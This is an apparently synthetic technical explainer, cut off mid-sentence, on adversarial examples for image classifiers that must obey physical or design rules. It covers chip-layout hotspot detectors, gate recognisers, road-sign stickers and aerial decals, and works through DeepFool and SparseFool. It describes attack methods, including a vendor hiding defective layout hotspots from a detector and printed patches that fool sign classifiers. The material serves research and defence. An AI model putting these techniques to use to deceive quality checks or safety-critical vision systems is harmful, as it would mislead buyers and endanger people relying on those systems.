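# Adversarial examples under hard physical and design rules

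## Adversarial examples, and what changes when they have to be manufactured

A classifier is a program that gives an input one label from a fixed list. In nearly everything that follows, the input is an image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates early instances of such attacks to 1988. Researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples existed for the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks, and one of the groups coined the name.

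Much of the research since then has treated images as files in which any pixel can take any value. A smaller body of work studies inputs that have to be made. A chip layout must pass the foundry's design checks before fabrication, and a sticker on a road sign must be printed and then captured by a camera.

### Perturbations and norm budgets

Suppose the classifier is a neural network F that takes an image x and returns a list of scores z = F(x), one per label, which add up to 1. The predicted label is the one with the highest score. An altered image x′ differs from x by the perturbation δ = x′ − x. If y is the correct label of x, then x′ is an adversarial example when y is still its correct label but the network predicts a different one.

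Researchers usually limit the perturbation δ to a norm budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where a norm measures the size of a change as a single number. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so a small L-infinity budget lets every pixel change, but only slightly. The budget is meant to keep the change imperceptible, and researchers assume that a picture of a horse is still a picture of a horse after such a change, so they don't check the correct label again. This assumption is safe enough for photographs of animals, but it fails for chip layouts, because a shape a few dozen nanometres wide can change the correct answer.

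An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. For example, NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either escape face recognition or pass as another person. Impersonating a chosen person is a targeted attack. The distinction disappears when a task has only two labels, since there is only one wrong answer.

### What the perturbing party knows

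A threat model specifies what the party making the change wants, what it can alter and what it knows about the classifier. With white-box access, it knows everything about the classifier, including the architecture, parameters and training data, so it can calculate how each score responds to each pixel. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

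With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can tell that a small change to the input is working because the confidence drops slightly. Other systems return only the final label, which doesn't show such gradual progress. NIST uses "grey-box" for cases between black-box and white-box access, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

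Someone who cannot inspect the model can also craft the perturbation on a surrogate model, usually one they have trained themselves for the same job, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model. One explanation for transfer in the NIST taxonomy is that different models learn intersecting boundaries between labels, so an input that crosses the boundary in one model may well cross it in another, though this isn't guaranteed in any particular case.

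### Files and manufactured things

Software can change one pixel in an image file by a single step without changing its neighbours, and the result is still a valid image. The norm budget and the range of pixel values are therefore almost the only constraints on a digital attacker. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) calls generating imperceptible, norm-bounded examples "trivial" in the digital domain but difficult in the physical one.

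In network security, adversarial examples must be valid traffic. NIST cites two research groups who found that attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, produced examples that could not exist as real traffic. Similarly, a perturbation involving physical objects must be physically realisable, meaning that someone can manufacture it, print it or place it in the world so that the sensor receives the intended change.

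The need to manufacture an adversarial example constrains chip layouts and road signs at different stages. A foundry will reject a layout file if its shapes break the design rules. Nobody inspects the file for a road-sign sticker, but the classifier receives only a photograph of the printed sticker.

### Chip layouts

An integrated circuit is a stack of patterned layers on silicon. *CAPTIVE* (Zargari, AshrafiAmiri and colleagues, 2023) works with three of the lower layers: the poly layer, whose polysilicon strips switch the transistors; the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring; and metal 1, the first layer of wires. More metal layers lie above, and small vertical connections called vias join the wires on one layer to those on the next. A handful of transistors makes a logic gate, such as a NAND or an XOR, and many gates make an adder or a multiplier. The foundry forms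 each layer by photolithography, shining light through a patterned mask to transfer the pattern to the wafer.

Designers commonly deliver a layout as a GDSII file. According to Cadence's *GDSII Stream Format*, such a file is a library of cells that contain polygons, paths and other cells. Each object belongs to a layer, and different layers typically represent different processing steps with separate mask plates. The file contains no pixels, so anyone using an image classifier must first draw the polygons as an image. In *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019) did this with square clips of layout 2 micrometres on a side. Each clip became an image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, one per nanometre along each side, with the value 1 inside a shape and 0 elsewhere.

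Faint changes are impossible in such an image because each pixel either flips completely or stays the same. The L-infinity distance between any two different layouts is therefore always 1. Flipping a single pixel gives an L2 distance of 1, and adding a solid square 40 nanometres wide gives an L2 distance of 40. No foundry would accept the single-pixel change, even though it is no larger than the square by either norm.

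SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules*, the design rules an American foundry publishes for its 130-nanometre process, require a wire on metal 1 to be at least 0.140 micrometres wide and at least that far from its neighbour. A one-nanometre pixel would be 140 times too narrow. The wire must also cover at least 0.083 square micrometres, so a piece of minimum width has to be nearly 0.6 micrometres long. Corners must sit on a fixed grid, and edges may run only at multiples of 45 degrees. In the aluminium version of the process, an ordinary via must be a square with sides of exactly 0.150 micrometres, and metal 1 must extend at least 0.055 micrometres beyond it on every side.

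Some rules concern more than one shape. One SkyWater rule forbids metal that connects to nothing. It is mandatory for reusable blocks and advisory for whole chips, and it does not apply inside standard cells, the ready-made layouts of individual gates. In the copper version of the process, metal 1 may fill at most 77 per cent of any window 50 micrometres wide. Whether a square of metal is legal therefore depends on its surroundings, and a limit on how much each pixel may change cannot express that dependence.

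An automated test called the design rule check (DRC) compares a layout with the foundry's size and spacing rules, and engineers call a passing layout DRC-clean. A second test, layout versus schematic (LVS), derives a netlist (a list of components and their connections) from the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist of the intended circuit, as KLayout's *Layout vs. Schematic (LVS) Overview* explains. If someone adds a piece of metal that touches two neighbouring wires, the three pieces merge into one wide shape with no narrow gap, so DRC may well find nothing wrong. But the two wires are now short-circuited, and LVS will report that the circuit differs from the schematic.

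A layout can pass both tests and still print badly. In advanced processes the shapes are much smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so diffraction distorts the pattern and small variations in the process can ruin it. A pattern likely to be manufactured with defects is called a hotspot. Engineers reduce the risk by adjusting the shapes on the mask and adding sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs), small extra shapes that help a nearby via print but are not meant to appear on the chip. They find the remaining hotspots by simulating the lithography, which is accurate but very slow for a whole chip.

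A neural network is a faster substitute for simulation. It learns to classify images of clips as hotspot or non-hotspot from examples that a simulation has already labelled. In Liu and colleagues' work, the simulation measures how far the printed edge lies from the drawn one at the midpoint of every via edge. A clip is a hotspot if any of these distances exceeds 2 nanometres.

Under this definition, an edit meant to fool the network can also change the correct label. Assist features are there to change how vias print, so adding one might pull a printed edge back to within 2 nanometres. "Non-hotspot" would then be the correct label, and the edit would have repaired the layout rather than produced an adversarial example.

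### Printed objects

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, describe the route of a printed perturbation as "virtual-real-virtual". It starts as a file, becomes an object, and turns back into pixels when a sensor records it. They write the input that finally reaches the classifier as

x′ = x + R(M(δ), c)

where M stands for manufacture, R for re-sampling by the sensor, and c for the conditions at that moment. In a purely digital attack M and R leave δ as it is. In a physical attack each of them takes something away, and the attacker chooses δ without knowing what c will be.

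Printing limits the colours and resolution of an adversarial pattern, and smoother paper preserves more of the pattern because it takes the ink better. The object also limits the design. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studies decals on vehicle roofs viewed by a camera looking down from the air, and requires each decal to fit on one flat panel. Software can paste a decal across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could apply that decal to a real truck.

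Lighting, weather, viewing angle, distance and blur come next, followed by the camera. In the aerial set-up, one camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide, designed on a 256 by 256 grid, ends up about 36 pixels across. The sensor averages away any finer detail before a classifier receives the image.

The road-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), adds two more limits. Digital methods usually spread the perturbation over the whole image, including the background, but someone with stickers can change only the sign. The change must also be strong enough for the camera to register, while a norm budget limits how large it can be. The range between these two bounds may be very narrow, and most physical attacks are not designed to be invisible. They use patches and stickers that a passer-by can see but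 has no reason to suspect.

Shrestha and colleagues distinguish attacks on image pixels, which assume the attacker can modify the picture after the camera has taken it, from printed decals, which modify the scene. An attacker using a decal doesn't need access to the computer, but has much less control over the image it receives.

### Attackers and defenders

In sticker attacks, the attacker makes the change to disguise an object. In attacks on hotspot detectors, the attacker also makes the change, to hide flaws in a chip layout. Liu and colleagues describe a vendor who sells a finished block of layout to a chip designer, who runs a neural hotspot detector over it as a quick quality check. The vendor has cut corners and adds assist features until the detector no longer reports the hotspots. The vendor cannot move the vias, since that might change the circuit, and cannot introduce DRC violations.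 If the attack succeeds, the designer later ends up with defective chips and wasted effort.

CAPTIVE, a method for hiding logic gates, uses adversarial perturbations for defence rather than attack. The attacker is a reverse engineer who buys a chip, strips it layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and uses a classifier to recognise the gates. Tracing the wires between them then reveals the circuit. To prevent this, the chip's designer perturbs the layout in advance so that the classifier mislabels the gates.

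The terms white-box and black-box describe how much the maker of a perturbation knows about the target model, whether that maker is a dishonest vendor or a designer protecting a chip from a thief. The vendor may be able to buy the buyer's hotspot detector or query it as a cloud service. The designer is in a weaker position, having to commit to a layout before the thief has seen the chip. As Zargari and colleagues acknowledge, the designer and the thief usually have no relation to each other, so the designer is likely to depend on a surrogate model and on transfer to the thief's classifier. The thief can also retrain that classifier on perturbed gates long after the chips have left the factory.

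A hotspot detector works from the layout file, so it receives every added shape exactly as drawn. But a gate recogniser works from microscope images of finished silicon, in which corners are rounded and edges uneven. The designer's perturbation must satisfy the foundry's rules and still fool the recogniser after fabrication and imaging, much as an adversarial sticker must still work after being printed and photographed.

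### Two meanings of printability

Both settings use the word "printable", but for unrelated properties. In lithography, a layout pattern is printable if its geometry will form correctly on the wafer. A via, for example, prints well if its edges land where the designer drew them. Colour printability is whether a printer can reproduce the colours of a perturbation. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that printers and screens can produce only part of the RGB colour space, and that a common remedy is to penalise colours far from a list of printable ones.

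That list is often generic. Shrestha and colleagues argue that colour printability depends on the particular printer and material, and that one can measure it by printing a chart of colours and scanning the result. When a file contains a colour outside the printable range, the printing software substitutes one from the edge of the range, so the printed perturbation differs from the one computed.

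A sticker attack needs colours that print, whereas an attack on a hotspot detector needs a pattern that still does not print properly after the change. If the pattern printed correctly, the vendor would have no defect to hide.

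## Stating the rules as a set of permitted changes

Without outside rules, finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem with one condition. Given an image x with the correct label y, the task is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

Some methods turn the problem round: they fix a norm budget and push the classifier's error as high as they can within it. To bring in the rules of a domain, collect all the altered inputs that satisfy them into a permitted set C, and require the altered input to be a member:

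minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ C

An extra condition can only remove candidate perturbations, so the smallest permitted adversarial perturbation is at least as large as the smallest unrestricted one, and a permitted one may not exist.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) say in *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method* that an adversarial layout should stay close to the original, belong to the same class, fool the network, keep the circuit working and satisfy the design rules. The standard adversarial-example problem requires only closeness and a wrong prediction, and assumes that closeness preserves the class.

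### The mathematical form of each rule

The difficulty of the new problem depends largely on the shape of C. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. If a search step leaves a closed convex set, it can return to exactly one nearest permitted point. A discrete set consists of separate points with nothing permitted between them. Binary layout images form a discrete set because every pixel must be 0 or 1. The average of two different layouts is not a valid layout, since its pixels are 0.5 wherever the two disagree.

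| Rule | Example | Resulting set | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed values | A photograph's pixels lie between 0 and 1; a layout's are 0 or 1 | Convex for the photograph, discrete for the layout | Read the file |
| Location | Stickers only on the sign | Convex in pixel values | Compare with a mask |
| Shape | Rectangles of fixed width | Discrete in a binary image | DRC |
| Spacing | Shapes at least 40 nm apart | Non-convex | DRC |
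| Preserved function | Same circuit as before | Discrete in a binary image, with no simple formula | LVS |
| Preserved true label | The clip is still a hotspot | No formula in general | Lithography simulation |
| Survival under variable conditions | The sticker works at several distances | Depends on the classifier and the conditions | Repeated trials, simulated or real |

The form of a rule also depends on the variables. If the variables are pixel values, a ban on touching some zone means δᵢ = 0 for every pixel i in it, which is a linear condition. If they are the coordinates of a new rectangle, the same ban requires the rectangle to lie left of, right of, above or below the zone, so the set of permitted positions has a hole in it.

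A good choice of variables can simplify the rules. *DiffPattern-Flex* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) generates layout patterns by first choosing a grid that records which cells contain a shape, and then the distances between the grid lines. Once the grid is fixed, the minimum width and minimum spacing rules are linear, because they only require certain neighbouring distances to add up to at least the minimum. Area limits remain non-linear, because an area is a sum of products of horizontal and vertical distances.

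*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) classifies constraints by more practical criteria: whether one can check the constraint without running a simulation, whether one can measure how badly a candidate violates it, and whether the search can break it temporarily and still get meaningful results. The hotspot label needs a simulation, but the simulation returns a distance in nanometres, so a search could tell a near miss from a bad one. The 0-or-1 rule needs no simulation, and a neural network will return a score for a grey image, so a search can pass through grey images as long as it doesn't finish on one. Where a rule is quick to check and the simulator works properly only if the rule holds, Le Digabel and Wild recommend checking it first. For layouts, that would mean running DRC before a lithography simulation.

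Survival under variable conditions is a different sort of requirement. In the notation for printed perturbations, where M is manufacture, R is re-sampling by the sensor and c is the conditions, one could ask that

P[label(x + R(M(δ), c)) ≠ y] ≥ p

where the probability is over the conditions and p is the success rate the attacker needs. No single image settles whether this holds. It also involves the classifier, so it replaces the condition that the prediction changes, whereas the other rules describe what someone may make.

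### The four rules for inserted assist features

The vendor in Liu and colleagues' hotspot study may only add assist features, and each addition must obey four rules:

1. It goes on the SRAF layer and no other.
2. It is a rectangle 40 nm wide and 40 to 90 nm high, in steps of 1 nm, placed horizontally or vertically.
3. Its Euclidean distance from every other SRAF is at least 40 nm.
4. It does not overlap the forbidden zone around any via. The zone is a square whose edges lie 100 nm beyond those of the via.

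The vias are 70 nm wide, so each forbidden zone is 270 nm across. The layer rule is a simple way to preserve the circuit's function. Assist features that do not print connect nothing, so the vendor doesn't need LVS to confirm that the function is unchanged. However, the rule also excludes harmless edits, such as moving a via by a nanometre.

The experiments used an even smaller set: six heights, horizontal placement only, and positions in 40 nm steps, 200 nm away from the clip's border. Liu and colleagues report that 180 candidate insertions were on average about 11 per cent of those available, which implies roughly 1,600 legal choices for the next shape.

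None of the four rules protects the true label, so Liu and colleagues also ran lithography simulations on the altered layouts.

The rules apply to shapes, but the detectors receive numbers computed from images of those shapes. Software divides each image into 400 blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes each block by the strength of patterns at different frequencies. For the smaller of the two networks it keeps only the 32 lowest frequencies per block, so 12,800 numbers represent 4 million pixels. An attacker who altered those numbers directly could not reconstruct a full layout from them, and would have no guarantee that any legal layout matched them. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls changes to a classifier's input numbers feature-space attacks and changes to the underlying object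 problem-space attacks. Liu and colleagues built the transform into the network as its first layer, which let them calculate gradients for pixels and apply the rules there.

### Why "at least 40 nm apart" is an either-or condition

Take two assist features, i and j. Feature i has its left edge at pᵢ, its bottom edge at qᵢ, width wᵢ and height hᵢ, all in nanometres, and similarly for j. The two are far enough apart if at least one of these inequalities holds:

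- pᵢ + wᵢ + 40 ≤ pⱼ (i is to the left of j)
- pⱼ + wⱼ + 40 ≤ pᵢ (i is to the right of j)
- qᵢ + hᵢ + 40 ≤ qⱼ (i is below j)
- qⱼ + hⱼ + 40 ≤ qᵢ (i is above j)

Each inequality is linear and would give a convex set on its own, but joining them with "or" makes the combined set non-convex. Suppose a 40 nm square has its left edge at 0 and a second one slides along the same row. The second square's left edge may be at −80 or less, or at 80 or more. Both −80 and 80 are legal, but their midpoint, 0, puts one square on top of the other.

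*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives the general result that a linear inequality always defines a convex set, while several joined by "or" can define a set that is non-convex or even in separate pieces. The permitted positions form two pieces in the single row, but one piece with a hole in the whole clip, where the second square can go around the first.

The four inequalities are slightly stricter than the Euclidean rule. Two rectangles 30 nm apart both horizontally and vertically are about 42 nm apart at their nearest corners, which the Euclidean rule allows even though none of the four inequalities holds. Permitting such placements rounds the corners of the hole but does not fill it.

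Fravel and Hildebrand (2026), in *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing*, study the same four-way choice for packing rectangles with clearances, and mention chip design as an application. One of their encodings gives each case a variable u that is 0 or 1, and requires exactly one of the four to be 1. The usual way to switch an inequality on and off, as in TU Delft's *Some constraints that take advantage of integer/binary variables*, is to add a large constant M:

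pᵢ + wᵢ + 40 ≤ pⱼ + M(1 − u)

If u is 1, the inequality applies as before. If u is 0, it holds wherever the rectangles are, provided M is large enough. For a clip 2,000 nm wide, 2,040 is enough. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 20 insertions, which form 190 pairs and would need 760 such variables, not counting those for the assist features already in the layout.

Letting u take fractional values makes ordinary continuous methods applicable, but it also allows the two squares to coincide, because every inequality gains 1,530 nm of slack when all four variables equal ¼. Fravel and Hildebrand call formulations with a large M "notorious" for this weakness and examine tighter ones, including one that needs only two 0-or-1 variables per pair. Yang and colleagues instead list legal placements in advance and forbid any two that conflict.

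### Hard constraints and penalties

A search that treats the rules as hard constraints accepts only members of C. Alternatively, the search can leave C, but a penalty, larger for worse violations, is added to the quantity it minimises. Attacks with printed stickers often penalise colours that are hard to print this way, through a non-printability score.

A penalty needs a number for each violation. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, provide a recipe:

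- The rule a ≤ b costs max(0, a − b).
- Rules joined by "and" cost the sum of their penalties.
- Rules joined by "or" cost the smallest of them.
- A value restricted to a list costs its distance from the nearest allowed value.

Under this recipe, two assist features in a row with a gap of 30 nm incur a penalty of 10. If one 40 nm square lies exactly on top of another, all four ways of separating them have the same penalty of 80, so the penalty doesn't steer the search in any particular direction.

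A search that only penalizes rule violations can also trade a violation for success. It may accept a gap of 39 nm because the detector's hotspot score falls enough to offset the penalty, but the layout will still fail DRC.

Simonetto and colleagues compared the approaches on loan applications, where the attacker wants a neural network to accept an application it should reject. The data must satisfy rules such as the formula that calculates the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. Few combinations of values satisfy an exact equation, so a perturbation that ignores it will almost certainly break it. The baseline was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the classifier's error and then pulls the result back within the norm budget. It fooled the network on 22.2 per cent of applications, but none of its outputs satisfied the rules.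 With penalties added for violations, 9.85 per cent of attempts both fooled the network and satisfied the rules. An evolutionary search that scored misclassification, perturbation size and violations separately, and required zero violations, raised this to 97.48 per cent.

On network traffic from infected computers, the penalty method had a success rate of 0 per cent and the evolutionary search 100 per cent. A low success rate under rules may therefore reflect a weak search rather than a robust classifier. The penalty method was also at a disadvantage because its gradients used only the convex penalties, and a separate repair step dealt with the others.

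Models that learn the rules from legal examples are less dependable than solvers that enforce them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 patterns with each of several layout generators and checked their width, spacing and area. The weakest learned generator produced 19 legal patterns and the strongest 89,726. For two methods that used a solver to set the distances, all 100,000 patterns were legal. They warn, though, that the solver may not find a legal solution in the time available if the rules are very strict and complex.

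A search can also alternate rounds of PGD with a refinement step that moves the result back towards the permitted set, as in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025).

### Rules as differentiable inequalities

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, treat rules in a very general form, g(x) ≤ b. Here g is any differentiable function with one output per rule, and b lists the limits. There are two labels, +1 and −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the prediction, so the classifier errs when y·f(x + δ) is negative. The problem becomes

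minimise ½‖δ‖₂² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y·f(x + δ) < 0

The rules may be linear, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, or non-linear, such as a limit on the ratio of two features. For two datasets from water plants, Nishad and colleagues learned a linear rule. They found a weighted sum of sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation, and required the altered readings to keep this sum low. Linear rules make C convex, but the whole problem is usually still non-convex because the region where a neural network errs has an irregular boundary.

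Their method, an augmented Lagrangian, combines penalties with adjustable prices. Let vⱼ = gⱼ(x + δ) − bⱼ be the amount by which the altered input exceeds limit j. Each rule has a price λⱼ and a penalty weight ρⱼ, and the method minimises

½‖δ‖₂² + Σ λⱼvⱼ + ½ Σ ρⱼvⱼ²

plus two similar terms for the misclassification condition. If an input satisfies a rule with enough room to spare, the method replaces vⱼ by −λⱼ/ρⱼ, which does not depend on δ, so that rule stops pulling on the perturbation.

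Each iteration takes a gradient step on δ and then raises the Lagrange multiplier for every rule that δ still breaks. At intervals, the method increases the penalty weights by a constant factor, up to a cap such as 10,000. Because the multipliers build up over time, δ can come to satisfy the rules without very large penalty weights, which would make the search unstable.

Nishad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier errs and every rule holds. With an L2 budget of 0.4 and 300 iterations, their method succeeded on 45.2 per cent of loan records and 97.8 per cent of records from medical devices. PGD, which ignores the rules, succeeded on 0 and 12.6 per cent. When they gave both methods more iterations and Simonetto and colleagues' evolutionary search a much larger population, the evolutionary search succeeded on 69.4 per cent of loan records and their own method on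 56.6 per cent.

The assist-feature rules fit this framework badly. One can write the 0-or-1 rule as a differentiable inequality, xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ≤ 0, for pixels between 0 and 1. But a pixel that starts at 0 breaks the rule as soon as it rises, and the penalty pushes it back towards 0 while it is below one half, so a gradient search is likely to end up at the layout it started from. The spacing rule contains an "or", and an ordinary lithography simulator supplies no derivative for the true label. All five datasets that Nishad and colleagues tested contain numerical records, so their success rates are little guide to how the method would perform on layouts.

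### Small changes and legal changes

For binary layouts, the squared L2 norm of a perturbation is the number of pixels that flip. The norm is a reasonable measure of how much a buyer might notice, but a poor guide to whether the layout is legal. If two 40 nm squares sit side by side, exactly 40 nm apart, moving one a nanometre closer to the other flips only 80 pixels, an L2 norm of about 9, but breaks the spacing rule. Adding a 40 by 90 nm rectangle in an empty area flips 3,600 pixels, an L2 norm of 60, and breaks no rule. Liu and colleagues' successful attacks added 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the clip's area on average, which corresponds to L2 norms of roughly 110 to 140.

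The same mismatch affects printed objects. The rules permit a bold sticker on a road sign, which may far exceed a norm bound, but not a faint pattern across the whole photograph, which would meet it.

Weakening a legal perturbation can also make it illegal. If C is convex and contains both x and x + δ, it also contains x + tδ for every t between 0 and 1, so any weaker version of a permitted change is permitted too. Legal layouts do not form a convex set. If δ adds an assist feature, setting t to one half produces a grey rectangle, which no foundry can put on a mask.

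## How DeepFool and Square Attack work, and where the rules break them

Attacks that must obey physical or design rules usually start from a method built for ordinary photographs. Zargari and colleagues started from three such methods for their gate images: DeepFool, Square Attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The raw output of all three breaks the design rules.

Each method repeats a loop that proposes a change, moves the result back within the limits if necessary, and decides whether to keep it. Moving the result to the nearest permitted input is called projection. To add a rule, someone can change the projection, the proposals, the test for keeping a change, or the variables the loop works on.

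### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

DeepFool is a white-box method that looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier and two labels:

f(x) = w·x + b

The sign of f(x) gives the label. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form a flat boundary perpendicular to w, and a perturbation d reaches it when w·d = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·d is at most ‖w‖‖d‖, so ‖d‖ must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. Only a perturbation parallel to w achieves this minimum:

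d = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Take an image of four pixels in a row, a, b, c and d, all starting at 0, and suppose the classifier reports a hotspot as long as this score is positive:

f = 2.5 − 3a − 2b − 2c − d

The score starts at 2.5. Here w = (−3, −2, −2, −1) and ‖w‖² = 18, so the smallest perturbation is 2.5/18 times (3, 2, 2, 1), or (0.417, 0.278, 0.278, 0.139). Its norm is 0.589. Every pixel changes, in proportion to its influence on the score.

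A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image. It computes the gradient there, takes the step above with the gradient in place of w, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. With two labels, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps tend to converge to a point on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. In the four-pixel example, this overshoot changes the score from 0 to −0.05.

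With more than two labels, there is a separate boundary with each rival. Let y be the original label and fₖ(x) the score for label k. For every rival k, DeepFool computes

gₖ = fₖ(x) − f_y(x) and wₖ = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_y(x)

and estimates the distance to that boundary as |gₖ|/‖wₖ‖. It then steps towards the nearest one, l, by |g_l| w_l/‖w_l‖². The nearest boundary need not belong to the label with the second-highest score. If one rival trails by 1 and ‖wₖ‖ is 0.5, its boundary is 2 units away. Another may trail by 3, but if ‖wₖ‖ is also 3, its boundary is only 1 unit away.

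In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiments, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, its average perturbation was 0.19 per cent of the image's norm, compared with 4.7 per cent for the single-step fast gradient sign method. DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation.

### What rounding does to the result

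DeepFool does not enforce any outside rules. This hardly matters for a photograph, because a tiny change to each pixel rarely takes any pixel out of range. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applied the rules of a non-image domain to the output of standard attacks, and the measured severity of most attacks fell by 52 to 99.8 per cent. Small changes still help keep some kinds of non-image data valid. In that paper, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises distortion as DeepFool does, produced the lowest share of invalid examples.

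Small changes are useless in a binary layout because rounding erases them. All four values in the example are below one half, so rounding them to 0 or 1 restores the original image, and the overshoot is far too small to prevent this. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) describes the same problem. An attack can treat black-and-white pixels as grey, but its small changes disappear when the pixels become black and white again.

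Scaling the perturbation up before rounding does not solve the problem either. Multiplying the DeepFool perturbation by 1.2 brings pixel a to one half, so it rounds to 1. At 1.8, b and c also round to 1, and at 3.6, d does too. Switching on a alone already flips the label, since the score becomes −0.5.

Two rules now restrict the changes. Pixels may be switched on only in adjacent pairs, a crude minimum-width rule, and pixels a and b lie in a forbidden zone. The only permitted change is to switch on c and d together. This lowers the score to 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5 and flips the label, so a permitted adversarial example exists. The change has a norm of 1.414, about 2.4 times that of the DeepFool perturbation. Scaling the DeepFool perturbation would never produce this change, because a, b and c all switch on before d does.

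If the constant is raised from 2.5 to 3.2, the same pair leaves a score of 0.2, so the label stays the same and there is no longer a permitted adversarial example. DeepFool without the rules still succeeds, with a norm of 0.754, only 28 per cent larger than before. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure a classifier's robustness by the average size of the DeepFool perturbation relative to the image. That average can be a poor guide to whether someone bound by rules can fool the classifier.

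The location rule is easy to add to DeepFool, because setting the gradient to zero at every forbidden pixel leaves those pixels unchanged. With a and b frozen and the constant back at 2.5, the step becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.5), with a norm of 1.118. But with the constant at 3.2, the step becomes (0, 0, 1.28, 0.64), which would require c to be brighter than white.

Only the small size of the perturbation keeps the true label from changing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged their perturbations of handwritten digits two- and threefold, and suggest that such large changes can actually turn one digit into another. One example shows a 1 beginning to turn into a 7. Enlarging a perturbation so that it survives rounding carries the same risk.

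### SparseFool: bounds inside the solver

Pixel bounds matter much more when an attack may change only a few pixels. Minimising the number of changed pixels is NP-hard, so researchers commonly minimise the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, instead. For a linear classifier, the smallest L1 perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. In the four-pixel example, it raises pixel a to 0.833 and leaves the rest at 0.

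In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) first tried DeepFool with the L1 norm on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. It fooled the network on almost every image and changed only 0.037 per cent of the pixels on average, but many of the new values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255. After clipping to that range, only 13 per cent of the images still fooled the network, and clipping during the iterations did not help. The attack relied on a few large changes, so reducing them made it fail on most images.

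SparseFool therefore builds the limits into the step itself. Each pixel i has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ, and the method works as follows:

1. Run ordinary L2 DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, and use the gradients there to approximate the boundary by a flat surface.
2. Choose the pixel with the largest gradient and move it until the image reaches that surface or the pixel reaches its bound.
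3. If the pixel reaches its bound first, leave it there and go on to the pixel with the next largest gradient.
4. When the image reaches the surface, check the label. If the network is not fooled, start again from the new image.

Modas and colleagues often place the surface a little beyond the boundary, at a distance set by a parameter λ. A larger λ makes the method faster and more reliable but changes more pixels. SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on all the test images. It changed a median of 0.14 to 0.29 per cent of pixels and took 5 to 10 seconds per image.

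The bounds can be tighter than the image format requires. Modas and colleagues also used them to keep each pixel close to its original value, which makes the changes harder to see. Setting both bounds to a pixel's original value would freeze it, so the same solver can handle a zone where changes are forbidden.

In the four-pixel example with a and b frozen and the constant at 2.5, the solver starts with pixel c, which has the largest remaining gradient. Pixel c would need to rise to 1.25 to reach the boundary, but it stops at the maximum of 1. Pixel d then needs to rise to 0.5, and the image reaches the boundary at (0, 0, 1, 0.5). With the constant at 3.2, the score is still 0.2 when both pixels reach 1, and the solver has no pixels left to change. Because this classifier is linear, that outcome proves that no permitted change, black-and-white or grey, can reach the boundary. It would not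 prove this for a neural network, because the flat surface only approximates the network's boundary.

SparseFool also comes closer to a binary image than DeepFool does. In each pass through the solver, every pixel it moves ends at a bound, except perhaps the last one. Rounding d up to 1 happens to produce the permitted pair, but SparseFool doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. With nothing frozen, it would change only a, which breaks the rule about pairs. Bounds on single pixels can express rules about value and location, but not about shape or spacing.

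### JSMA and one bright pixel at a time

JSMA is an older white-box attack that also changes few pixels. It is targeted. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, calculate how each output of the network responds to each pixel and combine the answers in a saliency map. If t is the target label, the saliency of pixel i is

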